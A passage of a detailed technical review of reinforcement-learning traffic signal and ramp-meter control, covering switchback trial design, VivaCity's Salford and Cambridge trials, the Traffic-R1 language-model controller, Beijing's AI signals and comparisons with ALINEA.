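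Field tests of signals often compare one block of days with another. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) describes a test of an adaptive system at 23 junctions. The researchers ran the old version during the evening rush on three weekdays in July 2016 and the new version on three weekdays a week later. Average queues were 15% shorter with the new version, but a quieter second week would also have shortened them. A simple before-and-after test requires that nothing else relevant changed. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which concerns computer networks, points out that a switchback needs the weaker assumption that other events do not coincide with the treatment periods. Assigning those periods at random makes a persistent coincidence unlikely.

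Switching between controllers can cause carryover, in which traffic left by one controller affects the results of the next. If conventional control leaves a long queue at five o'clock, the learned controller starts with that queue and looks worse than it is. After a switch the other way, conventional control starts with a short queue and looks better than it is. Both errors shrink the measured difference. The usual remedy is a burn-in period, where data from just after each switch are discarded. Hu and Wager show that when the effects of past decisions fade exponentially, the error without burn-in shrinks no faster than the cube root of the test's length grows, so halving the error takes a test at least eight times as long. With a suitable burn-in, it takes a test only a little more than four times as long.

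At a single junction, most queues should clear within minutes, so a test with periods of an hour or two could discard the first 15 minutes of each and lose little. Time of day is a bigger concern. Using ride-hailing data, Xiong, Chin and Taylor found in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) that balancing times of day and days of the week between the two systems improved accuracy more than any other feature of the design. Fine-tuning the switching times helped only slightly.

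At Lemgo, a coin toss could decide which controller ran from three to five on a given Monday, and the other would run at the same time a week later. Doing this every weekday for eight weeks would produce 20 such pairs. If the reductions again had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would shrink from about 8 points to 5. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends choosing the number of periods in advance from the expected size of the effect and the noise, which researchers can estimate with a dummy experiment. At this junction, they could run conventional control under both labels for a few weeks and measure the difference that appears by chance.

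Short periods would still miss slow changes, which only a longer trial could measure. For example, if drivers heard that the junction had become faster and started using it more, the extra traffic would affect both controllers during the test.

### KISLEK: back to a whole street

The follow-up project, KISLEK, again aimed to control several junctions together, but in simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* describes a model of a busy street in central Bremerhaven that uses real traffic data and includes a safety controller to check the policy's choices. The plan was to compare the learned controller with conventional control along the whole street. The project ran from June 2024 to December 2025 with the engineering firm BERNARD Gruppe as a partner, and had €141,254 in federal funding, about an eighth of KI4LSA's. The project page gives no results. Even good simulation results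 would not show that the method works on a real street with several signals, which was KI4LSA's original aim.

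## Greater Manchester and Cambridge: trials against established signal control

VivaCity, a London company that makes traffic-counting cameras, has tested a learned controller at more junctions than the single one in Lemgo, and against well-known baselines. Its system, Smart Junctions, controlled signals in Greater Manchester from 2020 and later in Cambridge. The company reports 23% shorter journeys at one junction in Salford, but in Cambridge car journeys took about as long as under a recalibrated MOVA system.

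### Cameras, cloud and cabinet

Cameras on the signal poles detect and classify road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023), by VivaCity, Weaver Labs and the public transport authority Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), describes the rest of the system. The cameras send their data over a mobile network to a cloud server, where the policy chooses a phase. The server sends the choice to a small computer in the roadside cabinet, which passes it to the signal controller. As at Lemgo, the policy can only request a phase, and conventional equipment enforces the minimum greens and clearance times.

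The policy decides every 0.6 seconds, so it needs a dependable connection. Data usually took 200 to 300 milliseconds to reach the server on the public 4G network, but twice in one week the average delay across all sensors rose above two seconds for about half an hour. When a camera loses its connection, the program fills in a fail-safe value, which keeps the junction safe, but the policy in effect no longer detects any traffic there.

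### Choosing a reward

Researchers at VivaCity and the University of Warwick published some of the work behind the system. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) used SUMO and three and a half months of camera data to model a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester. Their controller is a deep Q-network whose inputs are the occupancy of each lane and the current phase over the past 12 seconds. After the minimum green, it either extends the phase by 0.6 seconds or changes to the other road. There is no maximum green.

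They trained ten controllers for each of a dozen or so rewards and kept the best of each ten. The most successful reward was

r = d × (average vehicle speed ÷ speed limit)

where d is an estimate of current demand. Close to the junction's capacity, vehicles waited 8.2 seconds on average with this reward and 14.8 under actuated control, a cut of 44%. But a simple rule that always serves the longest queue, which the researchers call Maximum Occupancy, managed 9.5 seconds. Compared with that rule, learning cut waiting by 14%. The cut was 3% in lighter traffic and 33% when demand slightly exceeded capacity.

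These simulations had no pedestrians. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) added pedestrians and tested 30 reward functions. The table gives average waiting times in seconds at peak demand for some of the controllers.

| Controller | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, speed reward | 10.9 | 15.6 |
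| Learned, queue reward | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| Learned, delay reward | 8.6 | 850 |
| Learned, delay reward with 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 11.4 | 30.3 |
| Actuated | 18.7 | 51.6 |
| Longest queue first | 10.0 | 397 |

The delay reward gave the shortest vehicle waits by almost never letting pedestrians cross. A study that scored only vehicles would have ranked it first. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and a pedestrian who arrived at a random moment and never got a green would wait 900 seconds on average before the run ended. Changing the weights helped, but the best weights varied between rewards, and an engineer would probably have to find them again for each junction. The speed and queue rewards worked with equal weights, and their vehicle waits differed too little to rank one above the other.

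Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton think speed and queue length work well because they describe the junction at a single moment. Delay accumulates, so its value also depends on how long the last phase ran, which makes it harder for the network to learn what each action is worth.

### MOVA in simulation

*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton, 2021) compares learned controllers with commercial systems, which few studies do. It tests them in the VISSIM traffic simulator on three invented junction layouts. The table gives total delay over one simulated hour.

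| Junction | MOVA | Best learned controller | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane per approach, no turns, two phases | 27,188 s | 21,287 s | 22% |
| Three lanes per approach, four phases | 260,258 s | 135,221 s | 48% |
| Three lanes per approach, eight phases | 165,456 s | 71,246 s | 57% |

The 22% is a favourable estimate of the gain at the simplest junction. Another version of the deep Q-network caused slightly more delay there than MOVA, and the text gives the best controller's saving as about 3,000 seconds, half of what the table implies. Surtrac, an adaptive system in which neighbouring junctions share forecasts, also came close to MOVA's performance. The large gains came at the complex junctions, where the learned controller could choose among more phases and, in the last test, received the queue length in all twelve lanes.

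The researchers set up MOVA's detectors according to its manual, but they caution that MOVA has many settings that an engineer with local knowledge is supposed to tune. They didn't tune their own controllers to a commercial standard either. Their results therefore don't show how a learned controller would perform against a well-tuned MOVA, which the Cambridge trial later tested.

### Who was first

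VivaCity's first junction went live in January 2020 on the inner ring road where Manchester meets Salford (Dron, 2021, *Vivacity demos AI junction control*). Traffic Technology Today reported that by that September the system was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford at once. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, a company paper excerpt in Highways News, describes the next step, a single policy that controlled five junctions along a main road. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public-sector programme, puts the total at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years.

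In 2022, Fraunhofer quoted Arthur Müller's claim that the Lemgo team was the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning on traffic lights under real conditions. The claim is probably wrong, because there is good evidence that VivaCity's earlier trials used the same method. According to the company paper, reinforcement learning trained in a simulator controlled the Manchester signals. Both 2020 papers on rewards describe deep Q-networks and report that the work went on to control real traffic. The first appeared in August 2020, well over a year before Fraunhofer's article.

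VivaCity therefore has the better claim. Its chief executive, Mark Nicholson, also told Dron that the company was the first anywhere to use this type of technology to sequence traffic lights, but that claim is much harder to check.

Smart Junctions does not always use a learned controller. In Cambridge, according to the Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot*, control began on 7 July 2021 with Maximum Occupancy, which the partnership labels "not AI". A trained policy was due to take over in August or September. Accounts of the later Cambridge results mention machine learning but do not name the method. It was probably reinforcement learning, since the plan refers to training an "agent" in simulation.

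### The results side by side

| Place | Reduction | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six junctions, simulated | 45% | Average vehicle waiting time | Actuated control |
| One Salford junction, 2021 | 23% | Average journey time | Existing control, not named |
| Two neighbouring Salford junctions, 2022 | 13% | Average journey time | SCOOT |
| Pedestrian crossing on a main road in Salford, 2022 | 5% and 6% | Average journey time | SCOOT |
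| Cambridge | About zero | Journey time for motor traffic | Recalibrated MOVA |

The 45% cut was not measured on real roads. It is close to the 44% in the single-junction simulation, where the longest-queue rule achieved most of the same gain without learning. It is also a cut in waiting time, so it is not comparable with the cuts in journey time.

The averages given for the 23% are 55 seconds under the existing control, from 103,525 journeys, and 43 seconds under VivaCity's control, from 57,660 journeys (VivaCity, 2022). With so many journeys, differences between individual drivers hardly affect the averages. But drivers on the same day share the same weather, roadworks and traffic, so the number of days matters more than the number of journeys, and VivaCity doesn't give it. Traffic in 2021 also changed with the pandemic restrictions. David Watts, an engineer at TfGM, told Searles that the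 pandemic had perhaps reduced the opportunities for comparison.

VivaCity was running an A/B test that year at the junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, with its system in control from 7am to 7pm. The company does not say whether the 23% came from that test. If it did, and the two systems alternated over the same weeks, the pandemic would be a much smaller concern. VivaCity made the assessment itself, and wrote in Future Transport News' *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* that it would also try to have an independent party evaluate the system.

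The 2022 tests are better documented. Cameras recorded scrambled number plates upstream and downstream of the junctions, and a program matched them to get journey times. The upstream cameras stood beyond the end of the usual queues, so the controller could not improve its results by holding traffic out of view. The two junctions on Chapel Street are 150 metres apart, and the researchers measured them together, so a queue moved from one to the other still counted.

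The weakness of these trials is that they covered only a few days. VivaCity's system controlled the Chapel Street junctions on a Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and the comparison was with SCOOT on the same weekdays over two months. At the crossing, the system ran on one Friday using 4G, when journeys were 5% shorter than under SCOOT, and on one Wednesday using an experimental 5G network, when they were 6% shorter.

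Journeys were 3% shorter on the 5G day than on the 4G day, although the policy should have done worse with so much missing data. The 5G sensors had an acceptable connection only 61% of the time that week, against 95% or more for the 4G sensors on Chapel Street. VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM point out that the 5G connection was better at peak times, but they also call for more days of testing. Ordinary variation between days could easily account for the 3%, and perhaps for the whole 5% or 6%. The crossing serves the University of Salford and the tests took place in June and July, so a fall in student numbers could also have shortened car journeys under any controller.

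### The Cambridge evaluation

The Cambridge pilot covered the isolated Robin Hood junction, which ran under MOVA, and a busy group of junctions around Hills Road, which ran under SCOOT. The partnership planned to measure journey times for general traffic and buses, and waiting times for cyclists and pedestrians. It expected a final report in June 2022.

VivaCity says that its algorithm was "independently evaluated against a recently validated MOVA8 algorithm", but it does not name the evaluator or describe the method. Most of the findings it lists are about the sensors, which it says were as accurate as wire loops by day and night. The evaluation does not appear to be public. The only available results are statements by the company and its partners, so nobody outside the project can check how many days the comparison covered, how the evaluator chose them, or how uncertain the result is.

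Connecting Cambridgeshire quotes Nicholson as reporting "similar journey times for motor traffic to a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system". A company has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so this is fairly good evidence that the learned controller did not clearly outperform MOVA8 on journey times. VivaCity's *Cambridgeshire and Peterborough* reports a 1% local reduction in journey time and 30% less waiting by pedestrians when the system gave them priority, but it doesn't specify the baseline for either figure.

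VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM estimate that a 1% improvement saves road users £45,000 a year at a single junction. But if results at the Salford crossing can differ by 3% between two days, it would take many days of testing to distinguish a 1% improvement from no improvement.

### Baseline, site or measurement

The obvious explanation for the difference between Salford and Cambridge is the baseline. Engineers had recalibrated MOVA for the Cambridge comparison, but there is no sign that anyone retuned the Salford signals. According to VivaCity's own 2021 paper, SCOOT's performance often deteriorates by up to 30% as its calibration ages. The 2021 junction was probably under SCOOT, though this is unconfirmed. If retuning would have cut the average journey there from 55 seconds to 47, the learned controller's 43 seconds would be a gain of about 9% instead of 23%.

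SCOOT may also lengthen the wait at one junction to keep traffic moving at the next. A controller that doesn't account for neighbouring junctions can therefore achieve shorter waits than SCOOT at that junction without improving traffic across the region. MOVA does not make this trade-off, so it is a stronger baseline at a single junction.

The sites differ too. In simulation, the learned controllers gained most at complex junctions, and in Salford the gain was larger on Chapel Street than at the crossing. The aims may also have differed. Green time for pedestrians comes partly out of green time for cars, so equal car journey times with 30% less waiting for pedestrians would be a good result if both figures came from the same test, but VivaCity does not say that they did.

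The distance between the cameras could change the percentage considerably. The saving in 2021 was 12 seconds on a 55-second journey, or 22%. If the cameras had been further apart, so that each journey included another 30 seconds of free driving, the same 12 seconds would have been a saving of 14%.

A switchback test at both sites could distinguish between these explanations. It would compare the learned controller with the existing system before and after that system is retuned, measuring pedestrian waits and the seconds saved per vehicle over a route that includes the neighbouring junctions. If the Salford gain mostly disappeared after retuning, the baseline would be the main cause. If the gain remained and Cambridge still showed none, the cause would be the site or the difference between SCOOT and MOVA, and running MOVA at the Salford junction would help to decide which. If the two cities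 showed similar savings in seconds but different percentages, the cause would be how the results were measured.

The test should also include the Maximum Occupancy rule with the same cameras, to separate the effect of learning from the effect of better sensing. VivaCity already has the software, because it started the Cambridge pilot with that rule.

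## Traffic-R1: a language model controlling junctions it was not trained on

The Lemgo team had to build a simulation of its junction before it could train a policy. A city with thousands of signals would have to repeat that work for each one, unless a single policy could also control junctions it was not trained on. Traffic-R1, a small language model from 2025, is an attempt at such a policy. Its developers tested it on simulated road networks, then used it differently at ten real junctions.

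### Why most policies fit only one layout

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller takes 18 numbers and scores eight pairs of movements, so it cannot run at a T-junction with fewer lanes and three phases. Even if the sizes match, the same action number can stand for different movements at different junctions, as *BEVLight* (2026) points out.

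Early remedies were partial. To use a four-way FRAP model at a three-way junction, engineers had to remove some neurons and fill the missing inputs with zeros. MetaLight, a later version, still needed retraining at every new junction. Oroojlooy, Hajinezhad and colleagues (2020), in *AttendLight*, removed the fixed sizes with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network learns to calculate. It works in two steps:

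1. For each phase, the network encodes the traffic on every lane the phase uses and averages the codes, giving more weight to the lanes that matter most. The result has the same length for two lanes or nine.
2. The network compares these phase summaries with a record of recent phases and gives each phase a probability. There are as many probabilities as phases.

Oroojlooy and colleagues combined 11 junction layouts with different phases and traffic to make 112 cases in CityFlow. They trained one policy on 42 cases and tested it on the other 70. Its travel times were on average 13% longer than those of AttendLight policies trained separately for each case. The gap varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and in several cases the general policy was faster. Training the general policy for another 200 episodes at a junction cut the average gap to 5%, whereas training from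 scratch took 100,000 episodes. Each test covered one junction for ten minutes, and Oroojlooy and colleagues warn that the policy may fail at a complex layout unlike any it was trained on.

More recent work suggests that a policy transfers better if it leaves most of the decision to a conventional method. In *SelectLight* (2026), the policy only chooses among signal plans generated by model predictive control. When researchers swapped policies between two Chinese road networks, congestion was 8.1% and 2.7% worse than with a policy trained on the same network, compared with 16.1% and 29.4% for the next-best method. The policy in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) decides even less, since it only sets the blend of two max-pressure rules. On an unfamiliar network, it caused 2.4% more delay than a policy trained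 there. *CROSS* (2026) presents a general-purpose policy but found that rule-based control held up best on unfamiliar real-world data.

### Two stages of training

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids fixed input and output sizes by using text. The prompt lists each phase with the number of vehicles queueing and approaching, and the model writes out some reasoning, then names a phase. In principle, a T-junction just needs a shorter list. The model is based on Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards.

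The first stage used 3,000 traffic situations. For each one, a language model proposed a phase, a SUMO simulation checked its effect, and two of the eleven participating traffic experts accepted or corrected it. The training data contain only the experts' final choices, so Traffic-R1 had to develop its own reasoning. Its reward depends mainly on whether it names exactly the expert's phase and, to a lesser extent, on whether its answer follows the required format.

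Traffic-R1 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's critic network with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. If the model writes k answers with rewards r₁ to rₖ, the advantage of answer j is

Aⱼ = rⱼ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/k

Suppose the right phase earns 0.9 and the right format 0.1. The model writes four answers in the right format, but only one names the expert's phase. The rewards are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.325. Subtracting the mean gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.675 and the others −0.225 each, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. A penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model helps preserve its general language skills.

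In the second stage, the model controlled a simulated 4-by-4 grid of junctions in CityFlow, with 300-metre roads and up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The reward depended on queues and waiting times over a whole series of decisions and was split equally among them. A poor decision in a good run therefore receives the same reward as a good one, and only comparison across many runs can correct this.

*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection. Training that rewards only the final choice can reinforce a wrong reasoning step when the chosen phase happens to be right. Traffic-R1's written explanations are therefore a doubtful guide to whether its reasoning is sound, although Zou and colleagues count them among its main advantages.

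### New networks, familiar junctions

Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 on the Jinan and Hangzhou networks in CityFlow without further training. The table gives average travel time in seconds. Llama 3.3 is a general language model with 70 billion parameters and no special training for traffic. The figures for Advanced-MP, the improved max-pressure rule, come from the 2021 tests described earlier.

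| Network | Fixed-time | Max pressure | Advanced-MP (2021) | Llama 3.3 | Advanced-CoLight, trained on the test network | Traffic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 453 | 274 | 254 | 272 | 247 | 270 |
| Jinan 2 | 370 | 246 | 239 | 245 | 236 | 240 |
| Jinan 3 | 385 | 246 | 235 | 244 | 243 | 238 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 498 | 290 | 279 | 281 | 285 | 278 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 409 | 350 | 319 | 326 | 323 | 324 |

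Traffic-R1's travel times were 21% to 44% shorter than fixed-time control's, but only 1.5% to 7% shorter than max pressure's. Its advantage over max pressure was larger for waiting times, which were 5% to 51% shorter. Zou and colleagues write that Traffic-R1 outperforms even controllers trained on the test networks, but Advanced-CoLight, one of those controllers, had shorter travel times on three of the five networks.

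The Traffic-R1 tests did not include Advanced-MP, whose 2021 results were slightly better than Traffic-R1's on four of the five data sets. Travel times under plain max pressure differ by no more than two seconds between the two sets of tests, so the settings were probably much the same. If so, a rule with no neural network roughly matches the language model. Llama 3.3 also came within about 2% of Traffic-R1 everywhere. The training seems to have made a small model perform about as well as a much larger one, which matters for cost, but with little improvement beyond that.

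These tests of transfer are also easier than they sound, because only the traffic and the road network were new, not the type of junction. Every junction in Jinan and Hangzhou is a four-way crossing where the controller picks from the same four phases as in training, and the Hangzhou network is itself a 4 by 4 grid. *OracleTSC* (Jacob, 2026) tested another language model on a junction with a different structure from the one it had trained on. Travel time was 17% lower and queues were 39% shorter, apparently compared with the same model before training, which is a weak baseline.

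The paper's most striking comparison is with ordinary learned controllers trained on the same grid as Traffic-R1. On the test networks they mostly did far worse than max pressure, and Advanced-CoLight's travel time on Jinan 1 was 347 seconds. But Zou and colleagues give travel times for five such controllers on five data sets, once after training on the grid and once after training on the test network, and in 24 of the 25 pairs the two times differ by a whole number of seconds, such as 347.31 and 247.31, or 663.16 and 263.16. Separate simulations would almost never produce this pattern. The paper does not explain it, though it could be an error in preparing the tables. Until somebody reruns the tests, the figures are poor evidence that ordinary learned controllers transfer badly.

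Other teams have also obtained longer travel times with Traffic-R1 than Zou and colleagues report. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025), which presents a rival method, gives Traffic-R1 travel times of 278, 270 and 260 seconds on the three Jinan data sets and 311 and 332 on the Hangzhou ones, 2% to 13% longer than the original figures. *EvoSignal* (2026) gives 278, 269 and 263 seconds for Jinan, with a decision every 30 seconds instead of every 15. Different settings may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large could easily erase a lead of 1.5% to 7% over max pressure.

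### Accidents and ambulances

A language model has a clearer potential advantage in handling incidents, because an operator can describe them to it in words. Zou and colleagues turned traffic department records into 200 short incident descriptions, such as a school bus stopped in the eastbound lane, and checked whether each model chose the phase that the traffic managers had used. None of these descriptions was in the training data.

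Traffic-R1's choices matched the managers' 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice and 42% for LLMLight, an earlier language model for traffic signals. But two much larger general models did better, Qwen2.5 with 88% and DeepSeek-R1 with 93%, despite the paper's claim that Traffic-R1 outperformed larger general models by over 30% across the measures. The answers counted as right are also debatable. In the published examples, the answer is an east-west green for an accident in the eastbound lane but a north-south green for vehicles that have spun out in the westbound lane.

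In a second test, 5% of the vehicles on the Hangzhou 1 network were emergency vehicles. Controllers at neighbouring junctions acted in turn, so that one could send the next a message about an approaching ambulance. Emergency vehicles took 216 seconds on average with Traffic-R1, 223 with DeepSeek-R1 and 288 with max pressure. But max pressure treats an ambulance like any other vehicle, while real signal systems often have a preset rule that gives emergency vehicles a green light. Zou and colleagues did not include such a rule, so the 25% saving over max pressure doesn't show that prioritising emergency vehicles requires a language model.

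### Ten junctions in an unnamed city

According to the paper's abstract, Traffic-R1 now manages signals that affect over 55,000 drivers a day, has shortened average queues by more than 5% and has halved operators' workload. The version published at ACL, a conference on language technology, repeats these claims (*Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Three of the seven authors, including the first, list the company PCITECH as an affiliation. The paper does not describe the company's part in the deployment or mention any independent evaluation.

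The site is a central commercial district in a large, unnamed Chinese city. Its ten junctions are four-way crossings 600 to 800 metres apart, and they have cameras and radar. At peak hours the signals must include a pedestrian phase.

Traffic-R1 normally plans these signals a day ahead rather than controlling them live. A separate forecasting model, trained on 30 days of traffic data, predicts the next day's flows. Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a signal plan, which staff at the traffic authority review and approve before use. Traffic-R1 makes immediate changes only during incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues say that safety rules make full live control infeasible. Human approval is a strong safeguard against nonsensical answers, but it also makes the routine system closer to a timetable revised every day than to the controller in the simulations, which chose a new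 phase every 15 seconds.

The evaluation lasted six weeks and alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and control by human operators. It covered weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30, excluding public holidays.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | 9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | 4.4% |
| Staff hours per day | over 2 | over 0.5 | about 75% |

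The paper does not state a unit for the queues or explain why its abstract gives lower figures of 5% and one half. The larger figures may describe only the trial.

This is close to a switchback test, but each system ran for only three weeks, and Zou and colleagues publish no weekly figures. If average queues normally vary by 3% from week to week, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points and the 9.3% reduction is fairly solid. If they vary by 10%, the standard error is about 8 points and the reduction could well be due to chance.

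Manual control is also an unusual baseline. The trial did not include SCOOT, max pressure or a conventional timing program given the same daily forecasts. Such a program might have shortened queues just as much. The saving in staff time is easier to believe, since drafting plans automatically should leave people with less to do. However, any automatic planner might save a similar amount.

### Beijing's faster junctions

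In June 2026, Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported larger improvements from AI-controlled signals in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%*. The system covers 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district. At 13 of them, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21% after the launch and a congestion index fell by about 19%. Over a fixed distance, a 21% higher speed means about 17% less travel time.

The article apparently compares conditions before and after the launch, but it gives no dates, control group or definition of the index. It contrasts the system with traditional signals whose timings stay the same all day, but doesn't confirm that these 13 junctions had used fixed timings. If they had, almost any responsive control should have helped, and the 21% would be weak evidence for any benefit specific to AI.

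A separate system runs 62 junctions in the Chaoyang district. Beijing Daily, in *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), reports that delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15% on average and that vehicles on main roads stopped 25.2% less often. The article does not explain how the comparison periods were chosen either.

Neither article mentions reinforcement learning. The first describes a large AI model that analyses traffic and generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and the second describes five cooperating "agents" that diagnose problems and adjust the signals. 京报网's July 2026 report on the Sidaokou junctions, *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善*, calls them the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control, but it also doesn't say how the model was trained. Reinforcement learning may have been used, but these reports give no reason to count Beijing's gains as evidence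 for it.

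## Interstate 210: deep reinforcement learning against the ALINEA ramp meter

ALINEA, the standard feedback rule for freeway ramp meters, dates from the early 1990s and is a one-line formula. In 2017, researchers mostly based at the University of California, Berkeley trained a neural network to run 29 ramp meters at once on a simulated stretch of Interstate 210 in southern California. The network came within 1% of ALINEA's result but did not beat it. Other studies report that learned controllers beat ALINEA by 10% to 25%. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how researchers set up ALINEA and treated the queues on the ramps.

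### Why a queue at a merge costs so much

When a queue forms at a merge, flow falls, which is known as the capacity drop. A common explanation is that drivers accelerating out of a queue leave longer gaps than drivers already moving at speed. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022), which cites Hall and Agyemang-Duah (1991) for the drop, describes a second cause. In its simulations, flow fell mainly because vehicles from one ramp joined at a third of the freeway's speed and needed longer gaps.

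Suppose a merge can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour in free-flowing traffic but only 5,500 once a queue has formed. Demand is 6,100 for one hour and 5,000 after that. Without metering, the queue grows to 600 vehicles and takes another 72 minutes to clear, and drivers wait 660 hours in total. If a meter holds back only the 100 excess vehicles, the freeway keeps carrying 6,000 an hour. The ramp queue then clears in six minutes, and the total wait is 55 hours. But 100 queueing cars need about 750 metres of single-lane ramp, far more than most ramps have.

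### The ALINEA rule

At regular intervals, ALINEA calculates a new metering rate:

r(k) = r(k − 1) + K [ô − o(k)]

r(k) is the number of vehicles per hour the meter admits during the next interval, and r(k − 1) is the previous rate. Detectors just downstream of the merge measure the occupancy o(k), which is averaged over the lanes. The target ô is normally the occupancy at which the freeway carries the most traffic. The gain K sets how strongly the meter reacts to a difference between the measured and target occupancy.

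If the previous metering rate was 900 vehicles an hour and the measured occupancy is 25% against a target of 20%, ALINEA lowers the rate. With a gain of 70 vehicles an hour per percentage point, the new rate is 900 + 70 × (20 − 25) = 550 vehicles an hour. Most studies of ALINEA recommend a gain of 70, according to *A Novel Ramp Metering Approach Based on Machine Learning and Historical Data* (2020).

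*Coordinated Ramp Metering Control based on Scalable Nonlinear Traffic Dynamics Model Discovery* (2025) explains how the lights produce such a rate. Each green lasts two seconds and lets one vehicle through, so the meter adjusts the rate by changing the length of the red. The red lasts 2 seconds at 900 vehicles an hour and about 4.5 seconds at 550. The rate must stay between 200 and 1,800 vehicles an hour. If occupancy were still 25% at the next interval, the rate would fall by another 350 and reach the lower limit.

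Because each correction starts from the previous rate, ALINEA keeps adjusting until occupancy reaches the target. It needs no demand forecast, and its performance is fairly insensitive to the gain. Riehl and colleagues tested ten gains (on a different scale from the 70 above) in SUMO, with 20 runs for each. Their score combined queue length with occupancy above the target, with lower scores being better. Average scores ranged from 12.5 to 14.2, while the standard deviation between runs with the same gain was 2.3 to 2.7. The best gain was not significantly better than the lowest gain tested.

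### Ramp queues and distant bottlenecks

ALINEA's formula has no term for the ramp queue, so operators often add an override that releases vehicles faster when the queue approaches the street behind it. This protects the street but sends extra traffic onto an already crowded freeway. The HERO method is meant to avoid this by sharing the queue between ramps. When the queue on one ramp passes a threshold, ramps further upstream hold back more vehicles until that queue shortens, then return to ordinary ALINEA.

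ALINEA also works poorly when the bottleneck is far downstream, for example where the freeway loses a lane. Vehicles may take a minute or more to get there from the meter. In the meantime, the measured occupancy stays high, so ALINEA keeps cutting the metering rate and cuts it too far.

PI-ALINEA adds a term for the latest change in conditions. Onur, Dabiri and De Schutter (2026), in *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, give the formula in terms of density. With occupancy instead, it is

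r(k) = r(k − 1) + K [ô − o(k)] − K′ [o(k) − o(k − 1)]

where K′ is a second gain. If occupancy at the bottleneck has just fallen from 28% to 25%, plain ALINEA still cuts the rate from 900 to 550. With K′ set to 100, the new term adds back 300 and the rate is 850, because the earlier cuts are already working. In a macroscopic simulation, *Local Ramp Metering in the Presence of a Distant Downstream Bottleneck* found that ALINEA's performance deteriorated with a distant bottleneck and that the extra term improved it significantly.

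### Large gains in Toronto

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to ramp meters before deep networks became common. Rezaee, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad (2012), in *Application of reinforcement learning with continuous state space to ramp metering*, simulated a freeway in Toronto vehicle by vehicle. Their program stored values for a limited set of traffic states and estimated the value of any other state from its nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues describe the method as a form of Q-learning that minimised total travel time in the network. Travel time was 44% lower than with no metering and 17% lower than with ALINEA.

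The following year, *Self-Learning Adaptive Ramp Metering* (Rezaee, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad, 2013) compared states, rewards and learning methods in a simulation of part of Toronto's Highway 401. The learned controller cut total travel time by 40% compared with no metering, and a modified version of ALINEA cut it by 20%, so travel time was 25% lower under the learned controller than under the modified ALINEA. The 2012 figures imply that ALINEA itself saved about 33% compared with no metering. The two set-ups may differ, but the learned controller's lead depends on how well ALINEA does in a given test.

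A later simulation by the same group, reported in *Adaptive Ramp Control* (Abdulhai and Rezaee, 2016), compared controllers on Toronto's Gardiner Expressway and helps to explain where such a lead comes from. The table gives total travel time in vehicle-hours. The slides label one column only "TTTml", which is inferred here to mean the mainline total. The last column is the difference between the other two.

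| Control | Whole network | Mainline | Ramps and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metering | 10,276 | 6,998 | 3,278 |
| ALINEA with linked ramps | 6,660 | 4,601 | 2,059 |
| Learned, each ramp separate | 5,360 | 4,147 | 1,213 |
| The same with a queue override | 5,665 | 4,768 | 897 |
| Learned, coordinated ramps | 5,104 | 4,249 | 855 |

The coordinated learned controller resulted in 23% fewer vehicle-hours than ALINEA, with about three quarters of that saving off the mainline. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from better management of ramp queues, which ALINEA's formula ignores. The queue override raised total vehicle-hours for separate ramps by about 6%. Drivers spent less time on the ramps under every controller than with no metering, so metering did not simply move the delay there.

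### One neural network for 29 ramps

Belletti, Haziza and colleagues (2017) simulated a much larger stretch of road, 33 kilometres of eastbound Interstate 210, in *Expert Level control of Ramp Metering based on Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their macroscopic simulator, BeATS, divides the freeway into 200-metre cells and at each step adds the vehicles that enter a cell and subtracts those that leave. Traffic experts had calibrated it with real data. Each run covered four hours from noon, after a 30-minute warm-up, with demand peaking between three and four o'clock.

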